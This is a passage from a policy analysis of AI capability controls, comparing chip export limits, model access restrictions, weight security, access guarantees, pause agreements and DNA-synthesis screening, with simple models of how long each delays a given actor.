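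A failure in France would still be hard to interpret. Europe 2031 forecasts that by 2031 Europe will have slightly over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that France will have 37 per cent of Europe's share. That would give France about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute, far below the 15 per cent that China had in 2025.

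## Choosing controls that fit the cause

Ten countries are too few to show whether capacity or motive matters more in general, but a government choosing a control only needs to know what keeps a particular actor from a particular capability. A control aimed at the wrong obstacle costs money and changes little. A Chinese developer may lack chips, while a European ministry may lack interest. A terrorist group that has downloaded a model may still lack the materials to do any harm with it.

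### Which controls act on which cause

| Control | Acts on | Suits | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Supply | Actors that want to train large models and can't make enough chips | Smuggling, rental abroad, domestic chips |
| Limits on model access | Supply | Actors that need a hosted model and have no close substitute | Intermediaries, open-weight models |
| Weight security | Supply | Thieves after a model with no free equivalent | Replication, distillation |
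| Action against distillation | Supply | Skilled developers that are short of compute | New accounts, resellers |
| Access guarantees | Demand | Allies that fear a cut-off | Doubt that the promise will last |
| Shared benefits and agreements | Demand | Rivals that would otherwise race | Secret research |
| Safeguards on later steps to harm | Use of the capability | Anyone who may already have it | Suppliers that don't check their customers |

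Even where chips are the right target, some get past the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicted in April that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. These checks would help against smugglers but not against an actor that needs only a small model for one task. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, criticise American policy for assuming that danger rises with the compute used to train a frontier language model.

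Limits on model access depend on knowing who the customer is. According to the Atlantic Council, a restricted Chinese company can legally use an American model through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the restriction does not cover subsidiaries when the product is AI. Companies trying to stop distillation face a similar problem, since a fraudulent account looks like a legitimate one until its pattern of requests reveals the fraud.

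Weight security matters most for models that a developer never intends to publish. The American think tank IFP recommends guidelines for protecting weights from theft, with a prototype in a government facility.

Governments have fewer tools for reducing demand for frontier AI than they had for nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that leading in AI brings prestige instead of stigma, so a government that holds back can look weak. A campaign to make frontier AI disreputable would therefore probably fail. The fear that a foreign supplier will cut off access is easier to reduce, because the supplier causes it.

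### The RAND framework

In Sytsma's framework for RAND, falling costs steadily increase the number of actors for whom a capability is worth more than it costs. A control regime permits only some of them to have it. The gap between the number that want the capability and the number permitted to have it therefore widens, and the burden of enforcement grows.

Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold together, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions appear to be that the cost of acquiring the capability keeps falling, that willing acquirers outnumber what the regime will tolerate, and that policing the excess costs more than the regime can sustain. Governments can do little about falling costs, but they can reduce how much some actors want the capability and find cheaper ways to enforce the rules.

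A regime can afford to enforce a control for longer if its costs grow more slowly than the number of actors it has to watch. Suppose it has to watch ten actors this year at $1 million each, the number of actors doubles every year, and its budget is $100 million a year. If it has to inspect each actor separately, its costs exceed the budget after 3.3 years. If total cost rises only with the square root of the number of actors, that takes 6.6 years. Having a few cloud companies run a check on all their customers might come close to this slower growth, but sending inspectors to every customer would not.

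### An illustrative calculation

The framework also gives a rough way to calculate how much time a control buys. Suppose a capability costs C₀ today and the cost falls by a factor r each year. An actor that values the capability at V acquires it after

t = ln(C₀ / V) / ln r years

A control that multiplies the cost by k changes C₀ to kC₀, which adds

delay = ln k / ln r years

If the cost falls threefold each year (r = 3) and the control doubles it (k = 2), the delay is 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. This calculation uses the earlier formula, T × log₂ k, with a yearly rate in place of a halving time.

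The delay depends only on the ratio of cost to value, so halving the capability's value to the actor causes the same delay as doubling its cost. The table shows this for a hypothetical actor to whom a capability that costs $100 million is worth $20 million.

| Policy | Cost today | Value to the actor | Months until it acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $20 million | 17.6 |
| A control doubles the cost | $200 million | $20 million | 25.2 |
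| Reassurance halves the value | $100 million | $10 million | 25.2 |
| Both | $200 million | $10 million | 32.7 |

A government should therefore compare the spending and friction involved in doubling an actor's cost of acquiring a capability with those involved in halving its value to that actor. For an ally worried about losing access, halving the value may take a treaty and some reserved compute. For a criminal group, there is probably no way to halve it.

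The formula also shows why denial can't contain a capability for long. If the cost keeps falling at the same rate, a control would have to raise it 243-fold to delay the capability's spread by five years.

### Where the simple rule breaks down

The rule's full delay applies only to actors that were not yet ready to acquire a capability. An actor that values the example capability at $150 million would have bought it today for $100 million. After the control doubles the price to $200 million, that actor waits about three months instead of the full 7.6. An actor that values it at $500 million doesn't wait at all, and governments often worry most about such actors.

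Cost also doesn't fall smoothly when developers publish weights. Suppose somebody publishes the weights of an equivalent model in month 20. The actor in the table would have acquired the capability in month 17.6 without the control and now gets it free then, so the control has delayed the actor by 2.4 months.

The rule does not apply to an actor that wants the best model available at any given time because, as Leicht observes, the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Waiting does not help such an actor, and a control that doubles the cost could exclude it permanently.

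A control can also make the cost fall faster, if it pushes engineers to develop better algorithms or domestic chips. In the example, the cost would have to fall almost fivefold a year instead of threefold to cancel the delay. If the capability instead cost 100 times what it was worth to the actor, putting it more than four years away, a decline of about 3.5-fold a year would be enough. The delay from a control is therefore easier to cancel when the capability is distant, because engineers have longer to find a substitute.

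Finally, some months of delay are worth more than others. A separate RAND report considers whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence would fade, as leads in earlier technologies did, or reinforce itself. It warns against overreacting to a brief lead and against missing the conditions in which a lead becomes permanent. If leads fade, the value of a seven-month delay depends entirely on what people do with the time.

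### Who a restriction delays

Restricting a model affects everyone who would have used it, including people who defend computer networks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute. The chance that a member has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, which takes them just over a year on average. They can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. Defenders, who are often small organisations and volunteers, have a rate of 0.70 and take about 1.4 years. After one year of restriction, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have given the capability to the remaining 39 per cent of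 adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders.

This does not settle the argument in favour of release. Opportunistic attackers, who would never find a substitute themselves, gain the most from a free model, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Commey assumed the rates in the model, and each of its four release policies comes out best for some plausible values. The model is useful mainly for its method of working out the delay separately for each group.

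Commey also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model some time before the public. They gain a head start only if they finish deploying it before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take six months on average (μ = 2), adversaries keep the baseline rate, and the private period is six months. The chance that defenders are ready before adversaries get the capability is then 52 per cent. Extending the private period indefinitely raises it only to 68 per cent, whereas halving the time defenders need raises it to 74 per cent. A developer planning a period of early access should therefore worry more about how quickly hospitals and software maintainers can use the model than about how long to keep it private.

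### Whether denial backfires

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American controls speed up the spread they are meant to prevent. If a control multiplies the cost by k but also multiplies the actor's value for the capability by b, the delay becomes

ln(k / b) / ln r

With r = 3 and k = 2, an actor that comes to value the capability 1.5 times as much (b = 1.5) waits only 3.1 months longer than it would have with no control, while one that comes to value it three times as much (b = 3) acquires it 4.4 months sooner. Denial therefore backfires only when b is greater than k, so evidence that it makes people angry or leads them to look for alternatives is not enough to show that it backfires.

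Graylin and Rosenwasser say that three years of escalating chip restrictions opened no lasting gap, and may have hastened the loss of the American lead by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies and give it away. Their evidence can't show that the controls hastened this loss, since nobody knows how the gap would have changed without them. China also wanted frontier AI badly before October 2022. When a rival's motive is already strong, a control can't increase it much, so b is probably close to one.

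Their argument is much stronger for the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Withdrawing a hosted model barely raises the cost of training a different one, except for developers that were distilling it. For an ally that was only a customer, k is therefore about one, and any increase in the ally's desire for independence brings its own model closer. The order also applied to people inside American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born.

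They concede that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor a real advantage, and that export controls on such a model could be justifiable. They propose keeping American models open to the world and regulating them at home. This would reassure allies but leave Chinese developers free to keep collecting American models' answers.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues for a fairly narrow tightening of denial, in which Washington would sanction Chinese laboratories for industrial-scale fraud but would not ban distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies while hurting everyone else. Fedasiuk also accepts that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own, so stopping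 the fraud would slow their progress without ending it.

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions after saying that officials were finding American models' "watermarks" in many Chinese ones. The next day, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

These two proposals conflict less than their tone suggests. A penalty for fraud gives an honest customer in Tokyo or Paris no reason to leave, so it can raise k for developers that cheat without raising b for anyone else. The penalty would work badly if American companies responded by demanding so much proof of identity that honest foreigners went elsewhere. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* makes a similar distinction, accepting denial of access for military uses and adversary governments but warning that blocking legitimate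 foreign customers will send them to competitors.

Chicago Policy Review argues that restrictions that are too broad or unpredictable could push allies to build their own capacity or move closer to China. It adds that American leverage lasts only while the capability gap is large enough to make American access valuable. If open-weight models are a few months behind and good enough for most work, a threat to withdraw access is already fairly weak.

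### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer a rival something in exchange for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), analyses a race between two states, one of which is ahead. In each round, either state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Every discovery is useful straight away and has a small chance of being the decisive one. The state that makes the decisive discovery gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

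The leader and the laggard could instead strike a bargain. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same, and in return the laggard does no research. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard gets a steady supply of useful technology free, while the leader is sure of reaching the decisive discovery first and has only its own accidents to worry about.

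Whether both sides keep the bargain depends on the gap. In one worked example, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being decisive, and the loser loses four times as much per round as the winner gains.

| Leader's advantage | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | The laggard races | It has a good chance of winning |
| Two discoveries | Both keep the bargain | The laggard expects to lose a race, but the leader still fears one |
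| Three or more | The leader stops sharing | It would probably win anyway |

Surprisingly, higher stakes can make a bargain possible. When Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as bad, no gap between leader and laggard allowed a bargain, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. If discoveries have little everyday value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a bargain, but if that value is very high, both sides race whatever the gap.

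Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to non-nuclear states. Those states objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it, and some of them could have built one within a decade. The superpowers then added articles that protected civilian nuclear programmes and promised to share peaceful technology. The historian Swango denies that this was a real exchange, noting that the United States also helped some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that other states would not have accepted the treaty without the promise.

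The bargain is hard to apply to AI, partly because a leader can't easily share the harmless uses of a general-purpose model and withhold the rest. The theory behind the bargain also measures the gap between the two sides in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a lag of several months represents. Nor can a leader trade what the other side already gets through published papers and distillation. The leader would have to offer something scarcer, such as safety methods it has kept private or a supply of chips.

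Stafford and Trager find that paying the laggard often fails where sharing would work. A laggard that is only paid falls further behind each year until it can no longer threaten to race. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal at the start. Stafford and Trager also mention compensating the laggard by letting it use an AI model without learning how the model works. An access guarantee of this kind would have the same weakness, because an ally that rents everything gradually loses the engineers who could build a replacement.

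An access guarantee is more credible if the ally keeps some means of leaving the arrangement. It could hold a copy of the weights in its own data centre, or maintain a modest training programme with the supplier's help. Both would spread the capability further, so a supplier that mainly wants to limit spread would dislike them. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should bargain for access instead of trying to build frontier models, which they are very unlikely to manage. If their chances are that low, their threat to build was never strong, and they will need something else to bargain with.

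### Agreements that weaken with time

An agreement between rivals to pause development has a different problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop advancing, but their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. A follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that restarts two years later needs only 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, so it has to pay for more and more monitoring.

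Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Terms of the pause | Month until which both sides would keep to it |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement from the start |

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so the order of the rows is more informative than the months. Supply controls and agreements may also support each other. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A chip control that preserves the difference in compute therefore makes a later agreement easier to police, unless the control has made the rival unwilling to sign one.

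Monitoring has to become cheaper before the negotiations begin. IFP recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments may find it easier to start with criminals and terrorists, whose access to AI threatens both countries. Brookings' *AI Risks from Non-State Actors* collects essays by members of a US-China dialogue on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by such groups.

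### Controls on the later steps to harm

Once anyone can download a capability, controls on chips and models no longer affect who has it. Sytsma recommends using the delay these controls create to protect the other inputs an attacker needs, because those may stay scarce after the models are common. The inputs differ with the type of harm, so each needs its own control.

Synthetic DNA is the most discussed example. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus with a model's help would still need physical genetic material, which researchers usually order from a company. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that an order reveals what the customer wants and who they are. A supplier that checks both can refuse a dangerous order and report a suspicious buyer. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has signed an open letter asking American policymakers to make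 such screening mandatory. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and according to Big Think, the European Union's proposed Biotech Act also includes screening safeguards.

This control also has weaknesses. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that lists of known dangerous sequences will probably miss new ones designed by an AI system. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warns that current rules don't adequately cover them. If these machines become cheap and good, DNA could change from a scarce input to one that anybody can obtain, as models did.

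Rival governments can both adopt screening because, unlike a chip control, it doesn't require either to hold back the other's progress. ChinaTalk argues that China has particular reason to adopt it because its developers publish so many of their weights. China may also find it easier than other countries do to check that customers are trustworthy, which is the hardest part of screening, because it already verifies most people's identities.

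For hacking, the equivalent input is an unpatched flaw. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, but only against users who had not yet received the fixes. Delivering updates in a day instead of several weeks would remove many of those targets, whichever model the attacker used. Faster updates also protect against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worth having even if forecasts about models turn out wrong.

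### A procedure for choosing

The analyst starts by naming the actor and the level of capability it seeks. "China" is too vague, because Moonshot, an army laboratory and a provincial hospital want different things. The level matters because a control that can't stop anyone from running an existing model may still hinder the training of a better one.

The analyst next identifies the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would lead the actor to acquire the capability. Past changes are the best guide. If a developer's releases slow down after it loses rented chips, compute was the binding constraint. A well-equipped country that still trains nothing after its chips arrive was constrained by motive. The analyst then predicts how the actor would respond to a control, including what it would buy, build or steal instead, and who else the control would affect. The table applies these steps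 to four typical actors.

| Actor | Degree sought | Binding constraint | Likely response to denial | Control to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer in a rival state | Training near the frontier | Compute | Smuggles, rents abroad, turns to domestic chips | Chip controls and penalties for fraud |
| Ally with money and engineers | Dependable use | Trust in the supplier | Starts a national model | Access guarantee |
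| Ordinary company | Cheap use | Price | Switches to another open-weight model | Usually none |
| Terrorist group | Running downloaded weights | Materials and practical skill | Uses an older model | Safeguards on later steps |

The choice of control can depend on the capability. A government might let an ordinary company download a general model but object to a developer publishing one that was unusually good at designing pathogens. To judge that release, an analyst would need Commey's estimates for each group: how soon it would find a substitute, how much the release would add by a given date, and how many people would gain the capability for the first time.

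### Signs that a control has failed

A government should write down what it expects before it imposes a control, because it could later present almost any result as a success. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists assumptions behind American AI policy that can serve as tests, including that chip controls will hold back China's own chip production, that controls can confine Chinese AI competition to China's home market, and that rivals won't be able to free-ride on American models. The spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies is already strong evidence against the second assumption.

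Several other signs would show up fairly early:

- The black-market price falls towards the legal one. If a smuggled chip costs only 1.3 times the normal price, k is at most about 1.3 for that input, and the delay at r = 3 is under three months.
- The targeted actor keeps to its earlier schedule while allies or defenders fall behind.
- Countries that had no plans for a national model start funding one and give the control as their reason in private budget documents as well as in speeches.
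- The cost of enforcement rises each year while the number of blocked acquisitions stays flat.
- Dangerous orders move to suppliers that don't screen them.

A short capability lag is harder to interpret than the black-market price or the enforcement budget, because the lag might have been even shorter without the control. A government can collect data on both the price and the budget.

When a control fails, the right remedy depends on the cause, and it is not always a tighter rule. If smuggling has defeated a chip control, better inspection may restore it. If an ally has started its own programme because it fears being cut off, guaranteeing its access is the better remedy. If a control was meant to delay the spread of a capability by eight months, officials should also review it after eight months and check whether anyone has used the time to build the planned defences.
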